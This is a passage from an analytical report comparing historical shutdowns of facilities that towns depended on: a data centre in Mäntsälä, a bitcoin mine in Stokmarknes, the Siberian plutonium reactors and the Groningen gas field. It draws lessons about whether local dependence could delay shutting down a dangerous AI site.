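A data centre that supplied 70% of a town's heat was still disconnected, but several features of the case made the disconnection unusually easy. The case is therefore weak evidence that dependence offers no protection.

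The timing helped, because by late April the coldest weather was over and Nivos had months to prepare for winter. The effect of a January cut would have depended on how much of the heat the servers supplied on the coldest days, which the annual share doesn't show. If 20 GWh was 70% of the network's heat, the whole network used about 29 GWh, or 3.3 MW on average. If the coldest day needs three times as much, around 10 MW, servers supplying a steady 2.3 MW would cover less than a quarter of the peak, and the boilers would already be supplying most of the heat. If the servers could supply 5 MW in cold weather, losing them would remove half. One spare boiler might make up for the smaller loss, but the larger one could leave homes cold.

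The people who made the decisions also had little to lose. Ilmatar sold wind power and had no heating customers in the town. Nivos did, but it could say that Ilmatar had ended the contract and that the law required the rest. Nivos had been more cautious earlier, when it seemed the decision might be its own. It said in March that it would act against Yandex only if the EU required it, and Ahl warned that replacing the waste heat would set back the company's climate goals. Heat was thus one of the reasons Nivos gave for continuing with Yandex when cutting ties would have been popular. This mildly supports the view that dependence makes people reluctant to act, although the company had other reasons to keep a large customer.

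### Stokmarknes and its noisy neighbour

Stokmarknes is a coastal town in the municipality of Hadsel. In 2021 Hadsel gave a temporary permit to a bitcoin mine run by the company Kryptovault. The mine was a building full of computers that ran continuously to earn new bitcoins. It used about 80 GWh of electricity a year, as much as 3,200 Norwegian households, and cooled the computers with loud fans.

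Neighbours complained about the noise for three years. One man who lived 250 metres away said he had to close his windows at night to sleep, according to The Block's *Residents of a Norwegian town complained about a Bitcoin mine's noise* (2024). The company maintained that the noise was below the national limits (Sujha, *Bitcoin Mining Center in Norway Shuts Operations*), and in 2022 it tried to reduce the noise. Hadsel municipality came to regard the permit as a mistake, ForkLog reports. When the permit expired in early September 2024, the municipality did not renew it, and the mine closed within days. Kryptovault had gone bankrupt a year earlier, but the mine had kept running.

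On 14 September the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK reported that the mine had been the largest customer of the local grid company, Noranett, and had accounted for 20% of the company's income. Robin Jakobsen, a manager at Noranett, expected the remaining customers to pay about 20% more from the following month. Foreign outlets repeated the NRK story, often less precisely.

### Working out the increase

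Norwegian grid companies are monopolies. According to *Tariffhefte 2025*, a price guide from the national transmission grid operator, Statnett, a regulator caps each company's yearly income at a level meant to cover the cost of building and running the grid. The company collects that sum from its customers. Poles and cables cost nearly the same whether or not a bitcoin mine uses them, so when a large customer leaves, the others have to pay its share.

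Suppose the grid costs 100 a year, of which the mine pays 20 and everyone else pays 80. If the cost stays at 100 after the mine closes, everyone else has to pay 100 instead of 80:

Increase for the others = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 25%

Jakobsen's forecast was close to this. He estimated that a typical household paid 12,000 to 13,000 kroner a year and would pay 2,500 to 3,000 kroner more, an increase of about 22% at the midpoints. The difference from 25% could come from rounding or from costs that fall when a large user leaves, such as the electricity lost as heat in the wires. A 20% increase would bring in 96% of the original revenue, so it would be enough if the mine's departure cut costs by 4%.

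The increase grows faster than the departing customer's share. If a customer that paid a third of the grid's costs leaves, the others have to pay 50% more, and if it paid half, they have to pay double. An AI campus can use a hundred times as much power as this mine did, so a small grid company that relied on one for most of its income could face a much worse problem than Noranett did.

The 20% must refer to Noranett Hadsel, the small company that runs the local grid, not its larger relative Noranett AS. Noranett Hadsel had an income of 73.1 million kroner in 2023, according to its annual accounts, *Årsregnskapet for regnskapsåret 2024* (2025). A fifth of that is 14.6 million kroner, which over 80 GWh comes to about 18 øre per kWh (100 øre make a krone), a believable price for a bulk customer. Noranett AS had an income of 453 million kroner in 2024, according to the company profile *NORANETT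 AS*. If the mine had paid a fifth of that, its price would have been 113 øre per kWh, nearly three times the household rate.

### Grid charges, not whole bills

Noranett could raise only the grid charge, which Norwegian households pay separately from the electricity itself. Headlines reported a 20% rise in energy bills or even energy prices, as in DL News' *Norwegian residents cheer shutdown of noisy Bitcoin mine; energy prices soar 20%*. Sujha's account, which stays close to NRK's wording, says the "electricity rent" went up, a literal translation of the Norwegian term for grid charges.

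Official prices support this reading. Statistics Norway's *Business statistics for the electricity industry* gives average household prices for Nordland, the county that includes Hadsel, in 2023 or a little earlier. The 3,200 households in the comparison with the mine would each use 25,000 kWh a year, which gives the following bill:

| Part of the bill | Øre per kWh | Kroner a year |
|---|---|---|
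| Electricity | 47.1 | 11,775 |
| Grid charge | 40.2 | 10,050 |
| Taxes | 14.7 | 3,675 |
| Government support | −3.6 | −900 |
| Total | 98.4 | 24,600 |

Jakobsen's figure of 12,000 to 13,000 kroner is about half of this total and falls between the grid charge alone and the grid charge with taxes. The forecast increase would therefore add 10 to 12% to the whole bill, or about $240 to $280 a year. Any figure of $2,500 to $3,000 for the increase comes from reading kroner as dollars and is more than ten times too large.

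A sceptical commenter in Hacker News' *Bitcoin Mining Shutdown Cause 20% Surge in Electricity Bills* made the opposite mistake. The commenter correctly noted that the 20% applied to grid fees, but guessed that the increase was only 300 kroner. Hadsel has about 8,000 residents, so perhaps 4,000 households, and 300 kroner from each would raise 1.2 million, far less than the 14.6 million that the mine had paid. An increase of 2,750 kroner would raise 11 million from households, with businesses paying the rest.

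More persuasively, the same commenter pointed out that grid fees in Hadsel had been lower than in neighbouring municipalities, apparently because the mine paid so much. On that view, closing the mine ended a discount residents had received for about three years.

### Whether the increase happened

Noranett announced an increase in charges, but it is hard to tell how much of it reached households. The 2024 accounts of Noranett Hadsel cover less than four months without the mine. The company would have lost more than 4 million kroner in income from the mine over that time, yet its sales income for the year was slightly higher than in 2023, at 65.6 million. Higher charges for everyone else from October could explain this, but so could an increase earlier in the year. Profit fell from 16.6 million to 2.3 million kroner because the company's costs rose, not because it lost the mine, since total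 income also rose.

An increase of this size was also not unusual. Across Norway, what grid companies collected from households rose almost 17% in one year, from 35.57 to 41.51 øre per kWh, according to NVE's *Sammendrag av nøkkeltallene for nettselskapene*, the energy regulator's summary of the companies' finances. One mine in Stokmarknes cannot have caused that national rise, and residents may have struggled to tell how much of their own increase came from the mine's closure.

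Many of them may have paid less in total. Helgeland Kraft's *4. kvartal 2025*, a report from a northern power company, shows that the average wholesale price in northern Norway fell from 27.1 øre per kWh in 2024 to 10.2 øre in 2025. A household that used 25,000 kWh and paid the market price would have saved about 4,200 kroner, more than the forecast increase in its grid charge. The fall in price was luck, and households would have saved more if the mine had still been contributing to the cost of the grid. The lower price may help explain why the anger that seemed likely from the headlines is hard to find.

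There is no sign that anyone tried to reopen the mine. The mayor, Kjell-Børge Freiberg, told NRK that the municipality was very happy with the closure and would have to deal with the cost. He hoped to attract industries that could use the spare electricity to create something of value, and said "no one should think we want another data center". A county politician also complained to High North News that cryptocurrency mines created too few jobs for the power they used, and Norway's energy minister called them "a type of business we do not want". The national debate was still about tighter control in 2026, when Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S*, a parliamentary committee report, discussed a proposal for a national licensing system for data centres.

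Finding another customer to share the grid's costs could take years. In May 2024 Statnett limited new connections and increases in the area to 1 MW each because the transmission lines were full. The affected grid companies (Noranett, Noranett Hadsel, Noranett Andøy, Vestall and Elmea) wrote in a joint letter that they expected the limit to last until new capacity arrived, in ten years at the earliest. The mine had used about 9 MW on average, so unless Statnett lets a newcomer take over its capacity, Hadsel would need nine 1 MW customers to replace it.

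### Losing a supplier and losing a payer

Mäntsälä's district heating network lost heat that it needed every hour and that only other equipment could replace. In Stokmarknes the power stayed on, and the closure left more electricity for other customers. They lost the site's contribution to shared grid costs, much as Loudoun County would lose tax revenue if its data centres closed.

Losing a payer is less dangerous, but the loss can last longer. Nivos expected to have a new plant within eight months, while Hadsel's customers may keep paying the mine's share for a decade. Money is easy to supply from outside, though. The Norwegian government could have covered the whole gap for about 15 million kroner ($1.4 million) a year if it had thought the closure important enough.

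The way the loss was spread also affected the politics. Closing the mine let people living nearby sleep better, while every grid customer in the municipality shared the cost, which was about 230 kroner a month for a typical household. Those who wanted the closure therefore had a much stronger reason to campaign than those who would only pay for it. With a dangerous AI site, the neighbours would probably bear the loss while the benefit of closure was spread widely, and the danger would be harder to prove than noise at 250 metres.

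In both towns, divided authority made it easier to let the site be cut off. Nivos pointed to Ilmatar and the law, and Freiberg said the municipality did not control the rules on grid charges, so neither had to take full responsibility for the bill. A minister who ordered an AI site to close would have no such excuse, and might also face an owner more popular than a Russian internet company in 2022 or a bankrupt bitcoin miner.

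### Did residents know the price?

Stokmarknes is limited evidence because its residents seem to have learned of the forecast only when the mine shut, after three years of argument about noise. The Block suggests that they may not have foreseen the increase. They also didn't vote on the closure, since the municipality let a permit run out. Their later acceptance is some evidence, but by then the alternative was to find a new operator for a bankrupt mine that the council had wanted gone.

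People in Mäntsälä had more warning than those in Stokmarknes, because Nivos told them in March 2022 that it might have to replace the server heat with gas and oil. They had less choice, because the decision then depended on contracts between companies.

In Stokmarknes, Noranett could have published the 25% estimate much earlier, while the council was still deciding whether to renew the permit, because the estimate requires only the mine's share of the grid company's income.

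## The Siberian plutonium reactors that heated two cities

The reactors that heated homes in the Siberian cities of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk also made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and experts in Russia and the United States ranked them among the most dangerous in the world. Nobody in Mäntsälä or Stokmarknes thought the computers themselves were dangerous. In 1994 the Russian and US governments agreed that Russia would close the last three reactors by 2000. Russia closed two in 2008 and the third in 2010, each time soon after new coal-fired equipment could take over.

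These reactors outlasted the others because the cities needed their heat, but building the replacement took up only part of the delay. The two governments spent almost nine years disagreeing about what should replace the reactors and who should pay for it.

### One fuel, two products

Both cities belonged to the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, which kept them fenced, guarded and off public maps. Each reactor was a block of graphite with more than 2,700 vertical channels, most of them filled with slugs of uranium. Splitting uranium atoms heated the slugs, and water flowing past them carried the heat away to make steam. The steam drove turbines and warmed the water in the cities' district heating pipes. Meanwhile, some of the uranium absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium.

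Every uranium reactor makes some plutonium, but in an ordinary power station it stays inside spent fuel that the operator can store for decades. The Siberian reactors' fuel could not be stored that way, as von Hippel and Bunn explain in *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*. The fuel slugs had thin aluminium casings, designed to last a few months in the reactor and then dissolve easily in acid. After a year or so in a storage pond, the casings began to leak, and the corroded uranium inside could catch fire in air. The operators therefore kept sending the fuel to a chemical plant, which separated out the plutonium. As a result, heating the cities kept producing plutonium long after Russia had stopped wanting it.

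The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) that the three reactors together made up to 1.2 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 300 weapons at 4 kg each. Von Hippel and Bunn count about 200 bombs a year because they assume a design like the Nagasaki bomb, which needs more plutonium. But they estimate that Russia already had a stockpile of about 160 tonnes, so another year of running the reactors for heat added less than 1%. The US government worried more than the Russian government about this extra plutonium, which could be stolen.

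An accident would have harmed Russians first. The reactors had no containment building to hold in radioactive material and no emergency cooling system. Losing the cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction instead of stopping it, as at Chernobyl, whose designers had drawn on these reactors. If more than a few channels burst, steam could blow off the 2,000-ton lid. Russia's nuclear regulator told GAO that one Seversk reactor had a burst coolant pipe in 1966, a partial meltdown some time later, and an accident in 1999 that threw spent fuel onto the top of the reactor. The operators said the reactors were designed to last 20 years, but by 2004 they had run for about 40.

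### How badly the cities needed them

Officials in Seversk told GAO that their two reactors provided about 70% of the city's heat and electricity. In Zheleznogorsk, where winter temperatures can fall to −40°C, a single reactor provided 60% of the heat and 98% of the electricity. GAO reported that nearly 300,000 people relied on the reactors. The two cities together had only about 222,000 residents, so the figure presumably includes people in Tomsk, a larger city near Seversk that had bought heat and power from it since 1973. Diakov (1994) wrote in *The Cessation of Production of Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Russia* that the reactors supplied about 30% of Tomsk's heat.

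Zheleznogorsk did have some backup capacity. In June 2003 its operators stopped the reactor for 20 days of repairs, and coal and oil boilers supplied the city's heat and hot water, according to the environmental group Bellona (2003). The reactor was stopped like this several times a year, including once during the previous winter, without incident. The city could evidently manage without the reactor in summer and for short periods in winter, but relying on the old boilers for a whole Siberian winter would have been much harder.

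Rented equipment could not have filled that gap. The replacement plant that the two governments eventually agreed on for Zheleznogorsk could supply up to 770 MW of heat, more than four times the maximum output of the heat pumps that will use heat from Microsoft's servers near Helsinki. The figure for Seversk was about 1,800 MW.

### An agreement without a payer

Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced in January 1992 that the remaining plutonium reactors would close by 2000. The following year Evgeny Velikhov, who directed Russia's main nuclear research institute, took a proposal to the White House, where von Hippel then worked. A factory that made engines for supersonic bombers would switch to making gas turbines, at a cost of about $25 million. Velikhov expected the Russian gas company Gazprom to pay for installing them in the two cities.

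Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an agreement on this basis in June 1994. Russia would close the reactors by 2000. The United States would help it "identify" other energy sources but did not promise to buy them.

The plan was already in trouble. At a meeting in March, Gazprom had made clear it wanted the Americans to pay for the turbines and for new pipelines to Tomsk, at a cost of around $360 million. Gas did not seem to be an option for Zheleznogorsk, which would need a coal plant costing another $300 million. Later estimates for the two cities reached $1 billion. Russia's atomic energy ministry, which owned the reactors, also insisted on studying new nuclear plants, which would have cost $1.4 billion.

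Neither government would pay, and the agreement never took effect. Kudrik (2001) reports that Russia refused to let it take effect until someone had found other sources of energy. Von Hippel and Bunn add that Russian negotiators delayed the rules for monitoring the plutonium to keep the agreement from taking effect before then.

The heat thus strengthened Russia's bargaining position. The Americans were more anxious than the Russians to stop plutonium production, and Russian officials could truthfully say that they couldn't turn off the heating. Russia also had little money. The US State Department later told GAO that without American help Russia would have struggled to replace the reactors even once their ageing graphite forced them to close.

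### The attempt to change the cores

A cheaper idea was to keep the reactors but change their fuel. Engineers proposed replacing the metal slugs with a more durable fuel, made of enriched uranium particles set in aluminium, that the operators could store after use. The cities would still get their heat, and nobody would need to separate plutonium. The estimated cost was $160 million, of which the United States would pay about half. In September 1997, Gore and Chernomyrdin signed a new agreement to convert the reactors, and it took effect immediately. Russia promised not to put any newly made plutonium into weapons.

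The Defense and Energy departments in Washington fought over which of them should run the conversion, which held up funding for nearly a year. The designers then chose weapons-grade uranium for the new fuel because the reactors already used some, which they expected to make licensing easier. Von Hippel and Bunn thought this fuel would be more dangerous than the plutonium production it was meant to end. Weapons-grade uranium is easier than plutonium to turn into a bomb, and hundreds of thousands of pocket-sized pieces of it would have travelled to the reactors every year. The design team replied that a safer, less enriched fuel would mean a two-year delay or another $60 million. A second American laboratory found that the safer fuel would not cost significantly more, and the team eventually gave up weapons-grade fuel.

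Safety caused a separate dispute. The converted reactors would have a purely civilian purpose, so Russian law required a licence from the nuclear regulator. Alexander Dmitriev, a senior official there who had previously run the Seversk reactors, objected that the new cores would develop intense hot spots and considered the safety analysis grossly inadequate. The designers eventually produced a core that the regulator preferred, but the licensing process then had to start almost from the beginning.

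By then the estimated cost of the whole project had also doubled, and after Russia's economy crashed in August 1998, its government said it could not pay its half. The American share rose from $80 million to $335 million. Between 1994 and 2001 the United States spent about $42.5 million exploring the conversion, while the reactors kept running on their old fuel. An American official quoted by Bellona called the arrangement "a fundamentally flawed approach" because Russia did all the studies and the Americans could only review them and decide whether to pay.

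In the winter of 1999–2000 the atomic energy ministry proposed dropping the conversion and building coal plants instead. It had good reason to, because once the Americans had paid for new cores and ended plutonium production, they would have lost interest in the cities' heating. The reactors might then wear out a few years later with nothing to replace them.

### Coal, at American expense

The ministry claimed that coal would now cost no more than conversion, partly because it planned to refurbish old plants and partly because Tomsk would have to find its own heat. The cities rejected gas because Gazprom tended to cut off customers who didn't pay. A study by a Moscow energy institute suggested that Zheleznogorsk might manage without a new plant if it saved energy and expanded its existing boilers, but the two governments later chose to build one.

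Congress slowed the programme by forbidding the Defense Department to spend money on fossil fuel plants, although the department could spend it on refurbishing the reactors. The programme moved to the Energy Department at the end of 2002. In March 2003 the United States agreed to pay to refurbish a coal plant in Seversk and build a new one in Zheleznogorsk. Russia agreed to close the reactors as soon as these plants could supply a stated amount of heat and electricity.

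The agreement set closing dates of 2005 and 2006, which the Energy Department later described as placeholders. By 2004 the department expected to finish the plants in 2008 and 2011. GAO complained that Russia had little incentive to control the cost because it was paying nothing towards construction. The State Department answered that Russian contributions to such projects usually arrived late or fell short, and that closing the reactors early mattered more than sharing the cost fairly.

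### The interim measures that Russia refused

The reactors would keep making plutonium while the coal plants were under construction, and in July 2003 officials from both countries identified three ways to make less of it. Russia could leave the reactors off for longer each summer. It could close one of the Seversk reactors once the coal plant there had reached an agreed stage. It could also close the Zheleznogorsk reactor as soon as the coal plant there could heat the city, even if the plant was unfinished. The Energy Department believed the three steps together could cut production by up to a quarter, or a third of a tonne a year, which by GAO's measure is enough for about 80 weapons.

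Reactor officials in Zheleznogorsk told GAO that longer summer shutdowns, which could have begun in 2004, would be the easiest way to make less plutonium. But in November 2003 the first deputy minister of atomic energy wrote that Russia did not want to "waste efforts" on reducing production before the reactors closed for good.

Three months later the ministry also turned down $21 million of American safety improvements, a package of 28 projects that included better fire protection and emergency power. The two sides had failed to agree on how much background information American workers should provide before entering the sites. The ministry said it would make its own improvements. The Energy Department had refused to include stronger main cooling pipes in the American package, for fear of prolonging the reactors' lives.

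The cities' need for heat does not easily explain why Russia refused longer summer stops, since Zheleznogorsk's boilers had coped well that June. GAO thought the refusals cast doubt on Russia's commitment to the programme. The Energy and State departments blamed secrecy, because both offers would have brought Americans into working plutonium plants. They also noted that Russia was still willing to close a Seversk reactor early. Their explanation is more convincing, although secrecy did not prevent Russia from lengthening the summer stops without American inspectors. Perhaps Russia thought a third of a tonne of plutonium was too little to matter beside its existing stockpile.

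Officials at Russia's regulator told GAO that, because of the cold, they would keep renewing the reactors' licences every year unless a "calamity" occurred. The regulator had earlier made the reactors run at less than 80% of their previous power, and Dmitriev had stood up to the conversion team. But it would not close the reactors before a replacement existed, even though one of them had already partly melted down. This left the cities exposed to the risk of a serious accident in the meantime.

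### When the reactors closed

Russia wound down the two reactors at Seversk as the coal plant there started up. A new boiler and turbine began operating at the plant in December 2007, which let the operators run the reactors alternately and halve their output, according to a later GAO update. Russia shut the first reactor on 20 April 2008, eight months ahead of schedule according to *Russian Weapons-Grade Plutonium Reactor Shut Down Ahead of Schedule* (2008), a statement from NNSA, the US agency in charge of the programme. It shut the second on 5 June.

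The Zheleznogorsk reactor took longer to shut down. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, who ran the ministry's successor, Rosatom, said the reactor would keep running if American money for the coal plant came late, according to *Last Russian plutonium production reactor to shut down in 2009* (2008) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent arms control experts. Rosatom stopped the reactor at the end of May 2009, as the weather warmed. The panel noted in *Plutonium production reactor in Zheleznogorsk shut down* (2009) that Rosatom could restart it in September if the coal plant was not ready.

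Rosatom did restart the reactor. The panel's *Incident at Russian plutonium production reactor* (2010) reports that a fuel element failed on 4 February 2010 and the operators had to stop the reactor for two days. The reactor was then 46 years old and running through one more winter because its replacement was late. World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks end of a nuclear era* (2010) reports that the last new turbine passed acceptance in March 2010. Russia closed the reactor for good on 15 April.

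This is a very close match between a substitute and a shutdown. It fits the view that dependence delays a shutdown and counts against the more pessimistic view that it blocks one.

### What the replacement cost

The Energy Department estimated in April 2003 that the two plants would cost $466 million. A year later its officials were warning of $1 billion, because of Russian inflation, higher labour costs and a Seversk design that turned out to be unfinished. The later figures measure different things:

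| Date | What the figure covers | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | First estimate for both plants | 466 |
| 2006 | Revised estimate for both plants | 957.5 |
| February 2008 | US commitment | 926 |
| April 2010 | US funding, as reported at the final closure | 728 |

The 2006 figure comes from NNSA's *Elimination of Weapons Grade Plutonium Production*, which gives $387 million for Seversk and $570.5 million for Zheleznogorsk. Digges's *Seversk plutonium reactors to shut down ahead of schedule* (2008) reports the American commitment, and Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* gives the $728 million. Interfax attributes its number to earlier reports and counts only American money, but Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also helped pay for the Zheleznogorsk plant. The final cost was therefore probably one and a half to two times the first estimate.

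Even the highest of these figures comes to about $3,200 for each of the 300,000 people who relied on the reactors. That was a lot of money for Russia in 1998, but the United States could have afforded it at any time.

### Would the reactors have closed sooner without the heat?

By the end of 1992 Russia had closed ten of its thirteen plutonium production reactors. If the other three stayed open because they supplied heat, nobody should have relied on the ten for heating. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) gives enough detail on each reactor to check this.

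Eight of the ten fit. The five reactors at Mayak, a site in the Urals, the first reactor at Seversk and the first two at Zheleznogorsk all used water once and discharged it. The other two, both at Seversk, supplied heat. One, EI-2, was the first Soviet reactor built for both purposes and could provide 200 MW of heat for housing. The other, ADE-3, had nearly the same design as the two that stayed open. World Nuclear News says that ADE-3 produced no power, but Diakov and Nuclear Engineering International's *Decommissioning plutonium reactors* both describe it as a dual-purpose reactor. The sources also differ over whether it closed in 1990 or 1992.

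| | Closed by 1992 | Still running |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied heat | 2 | 3 |
| Supplied no heat | 8 | 0 |

The three reactors that Russia kept all supplied heat, but they were also the newest, so their survival is weak evidence that heat mattered. Only five of the reactors supplied heat, and if Russia had chosen three at random, the chance of picking all three from those five would have been 10 in 286, or 3.5%. However, the three started up from 1964 onwards and all the others had started by 1961, so a government that closed its oldest reactors first would have kept the same three.

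Two reactors at Zheleznogorsk help separate the effect of age on closure from the effect of supplying heat. ADE-1 and ADE-2, the site's second and third reactors, started in 1961 and 1964. They had the same design bureau and planned power, and stood inside the same mountain. ADE-1 was also meant to produce energy for the city but never did, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia closed it in 1992, after 31 years. ADE-2 reached that age in 1995 and ran for another 15 years. The three-year age difference cannot explain the longer run, and the obvious remaining difference is that ADE-2 heated the city.

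Seversk could close EI-2 and ADE-3 early because its two other reactors could produce more heat and power than residents needed, even in 2004. Supplying heat therefore protected only the last reactors, which no others could replace.

An American reactor offers similar evidence. The N-reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium and also electricity, which was sold to a large grid with many other sources of power. The US government stopped the reactor for safety improvements in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and never restarted it.

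### Why it took so long

A lack of money, the most obvious alternative explanation for the delay, mattered because the cities needed the heat. Rosatom was spending about $40 million a year to run the Zheleznogorsk reactor. If nobody had needed the heat, closing it would have saved money, and the Americans would have had no coal plant to pay for. But the cities needed a replacement source of heat, and the lack of money determined how long they waited for it.

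Judging roughly from the dates, the disagreement about payment and the failed conversion delayed the closures by nearly nine years. After the deal of March 2003, it took five years to close the first Seversk reactor and seven to close the one at Zheleznogorsk, including design, permits and construction. At Seversk, construction began in April 2005 and produced the first new boiler in less than three years. Had the governments made the same deal in June 1994 and worked at the same pace, the reactors would have closed between 1999 and 2001, close to the original deadline. At up to 1.2 tonnes a year, the delay added as much as 10 tonnes of plutonium, enough for about 2,600 weapons by GAO's measure.

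Bureaucracy added a smaller delay. GAO counted 17 organisations in the programme, besides many Russian subcontractors. At Zheleznogorsk, the ministry, the reactor's operator and a local power utility argued for nine months about the value of the land for the coal plant. The American contractor said its schedule slipped day by day during the dispute.

The closures also threatened jobs, a separate source of resistance that is easier to study in company towns. A deputy minister predicted in 2002 that closure would eliminate 5,000 to 7,000 jobs in Zheleznogorsk and 5,000 to 6,000 in Seversk. Energy Department officials feared that Russia might keep the reactors open to preserve those jobs. Tomsk's city council had earlier approved a new nuclear heating station as a replacement, largely to keep the reactor workers employed. But Russia closed the Seversk reactors ahead of schedule, so concern about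 jobs does not seem to have delayed the closures once the heat supply was secure.

### Keeping the heat and removing the danger

The failed conversion was meant to stop the reactors from making plutonium while keeping their heat, much as an operator might shut down a dangerous AI model while keeping the heat from its servers. This is far easier with servers, because their heat does not depend on what they compute and the operator only has to run something else on them. The reactors' heat and plutonium came from the same fuel, so engineers had to invent a new fuel, redesign the core and persuade a regulator that it was safe.

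Access would still be a problem. To accept a model shutdown in place of a computing shutdown, an official must be able to check what the servers are doing, and an AI company may be as reluctant to admit inspectors as the atomic energy ministry was. If the official cannot check, the servers have to stop and the town needs another source of heat, as Zheleznogorsk did, although probably on a much smaller scale.

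Speed is a more serious difference. The plutonium accumulated slowly and predictably, in stores that guards and, eventually, American monitors could watch. Both governments could treat another year of production as regrettable but tolerable. An AI system that was attacking computer networks might do most of its damage in the first week, so a replacement coal plant that was five years away would come too late.

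The risk of a reactor accident is a better comparison, because an accident could have happened on any day and spread radioactive material within hours. Officials accepted that risk for 16 years after signing the first agreement, though they had the power to close the reactors and some of them knew the reactors' faults in detail. No catastrophe followed, but the accidents at Seversk and the fuel failure in the final winter suggest that this was partly luck.

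This settlement may also be hard to repeat. One government owned the reactors, and a richer foreign government wanted them closed enough to pay for two power stations. A town heated by an AI site might have no one willing to pay for a replacement. If it did, the site's owner could follow Russia's example and hold out for a better offer. Agreeing who would pay for replacement heat before the site opened would remove most of the owner's gain from holding out.

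The plutonium the reactors had made remained after they closed. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the amount from their last years at 15 tons, still in storage at Zheleznogorsk. Guards can count that plutonium and lock it up, but no one can promise to do the same for copies of an AI model that have left the site.

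## The Groningen gas field

Russia was short of money when it agreed to close the Siberian reactors, and it ran them in closed cities whose residents had little say. The Netherlands was rich and had independent courts and a free press. A gas field under its northern province of Groningen heated most of the country's homes but caused earthquakes. In January 2013 the mining regulator advised the government to cut production as fast as was realistic, for the safety of the people living above the field. Production rose that year, and the field kept operating until October 2023. The need for heating explains part of the delay, but until about 2017 the state's income from gas explains more.

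### How the country came to rely on one field

Prospectors found the gas in 1959. NAM, a joint venture of the companies now called Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting it in 1963, and Dutch households switched to gas for heating and cooking. *Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, puts the country's earnings from the field at about €363 billion over sixty years, or roughly €20,000 for each person now living in the Netherlands. In 1985, the best year, the state's gas income equalled 5% of the economy. The oil companies and the economics ministry ran the business through a partnership whose founding agreement stayed secret until 2018.

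Imported gas could not simply take over, because Groningen gas is about 14% nitrogen, which does not burn. Dutch boilers and cookers have nozzles sized for this weaker gas. At a given pressure, the heat that passes through a nozzle follows a simple rule:

Heat delivered ∝ calorific value ÷ √(density relative to air)

Pure methane is a reasonable approximation of imported gas. It has a calorific value of 39.8 MJ per cubic metre and is 0.555 times as dense as air, which gives it a Wobbe index (calorific value divided by the square root of relative density) of 53.4. The index for Groningen gas is about 44. A Dutch boiler fed with methane would therefore receive over a fifth more energy than its makers intended, and might burn the gas incompletely and give off carbon monoxide. If a plant adds nitrogen to make a mixture that is 14% nitrogen by volume, the calorific value falls to 34.2 and the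 relative density rises to 0.613. This lowers the Wobbe index to 43.7, and the boiler works normally.

Replacing Groningen's gas therefore required nitrogen plants as well as imported gas. By 2012 the grid operator, Gasunie Transport Services, could already convert 20 billion cubic metres of gas a year. Large factories could also refit their equipment to burn imported gas directly.

### The earthquakes

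Removing the gas lowers the pressure in the rock, which settles and slips along old faults. NAM dismissed the idea that this caused earthquakes until an official study confirmed it in 1993. For years afterwards, everyone involved treated magnitude 3.9 as the strongest possible earthquake, although the study behind that figure gave only an 84% chance that none would exceed it.

In August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 quake struck near the village of Huizinge. A quake of that size would be minor in most places, but Groningen's quakes start only about 3 km down, and its soft clay can amplify the shaking. The ground at Huizinge shook as hard as it had in the Dutch city of Roermond in 1992, during a natural quake of magnitude 5.8. *Reassessment of the probability of higher magnitude earthquakes* (Muntendam-Bos and de Waal, 2013), written by two staff members of the regulator, State Supervision of Mines,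 reexamined how strong the quakes could become. According to the inquiry, it used only the quakes from this field and concluded that the data could not support any upper limit. The regulator warned that stronger quakes might kill people and called for lower production.

### More gas after the warning

The economics minister, Henk Kamp, ordered further studies and did not cut production. His civil servants withheld information that GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, had given them in November 2012. GasTerra had told them that the country could take about 20 billion cubic metres a year less from Groningen by converting other gas. It thought 27 billion a year from the field would be enough to keep supply secure.

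In May 2013, after a cold spring, GasTerra warned the ministry that the year's production would be high and offered to limit it. Civil servants told the company to carry on. The field produced 54 billion cubic metres in 2013, twice what GasTerra had said was needed for supply. Since 2010, the company had been trying to sell as much as its long-term limit allowed, partly by persuading power stations to burn Groningen gas. It paid bonuses for getting close to that limit. Its supervisory board, which included a government representative, rated the 2013 sales performance ten out of ten.

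GasTerra's figure of 27 billion cubic metres may have been too low. Kamp later recalled hearing 30 billion, or 40 billion if NAM had to extract gas at an even rate all year. Some experts thought sudden changes in the rate set off earthquakes, but keeping it even meant extracting at the winter level through the summer, so this precaution became an argument for extracting more gas. Even if supply required 40 billion, the field produced 14 billion more than that in 2013.

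The following year gives clearer evidence about motive. Kamp proposed a cap of 40 billion cubic metres for 2014, as the regulator advised. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted more because of the budget, and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. The weather was then warm, so people needed less heating. Kamp stressed to GasTerra that the budget depended on the planned income, and a search began for enough buyers to reach the cap. If the government had worried only about cold homes, it would have been glad to produce less in a mild winter.

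### From caps to closure

Residents and local authorities had more success in court than in parliament. In November 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, set a lower limit than the minister had. In 2017 it rejected his plan to allow 21.6 billion cubic metres a year for five years, because he had not properly weighed the danger to residents. The same year another court ordered an investigation into whether NAM was criminally liable for the damage. Shell and ExxonMobil, which had lobbied to keep production up, now wanted the state to take responsibility for the amount extracted, and both were drawing up plans to stop.

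| Period | What the figure is | Billion m³ a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Production | 54 |
| 2014 | Cap | 42.5 |
| Start of 2018 | Cap | 21.6 |
| February 2018 | Maximum advised by the regulator | 12 |
| Year from October 2022 | Cap | 2.8 |
| From October 2023 | Production | 0 |

After a magnitude 3.4 quake at Zeerijp in January 2018, the regulator, State Supervision of Mines, called for a substantial cut in gas production. It said the cut might affect the gas supply to households, but that it would not take this into account because balancing safety against supply was the minister's job, according to EPmag's *Regulator*. In *Gas production needs to be reduced significantly* (2018), it said it could not predict which quakes would occur at which level of production, and chose to be cautious. The Russian nuclear regulator, by contrast, had kept renewing the Siberian reactors' licences because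 the cities needed heat.

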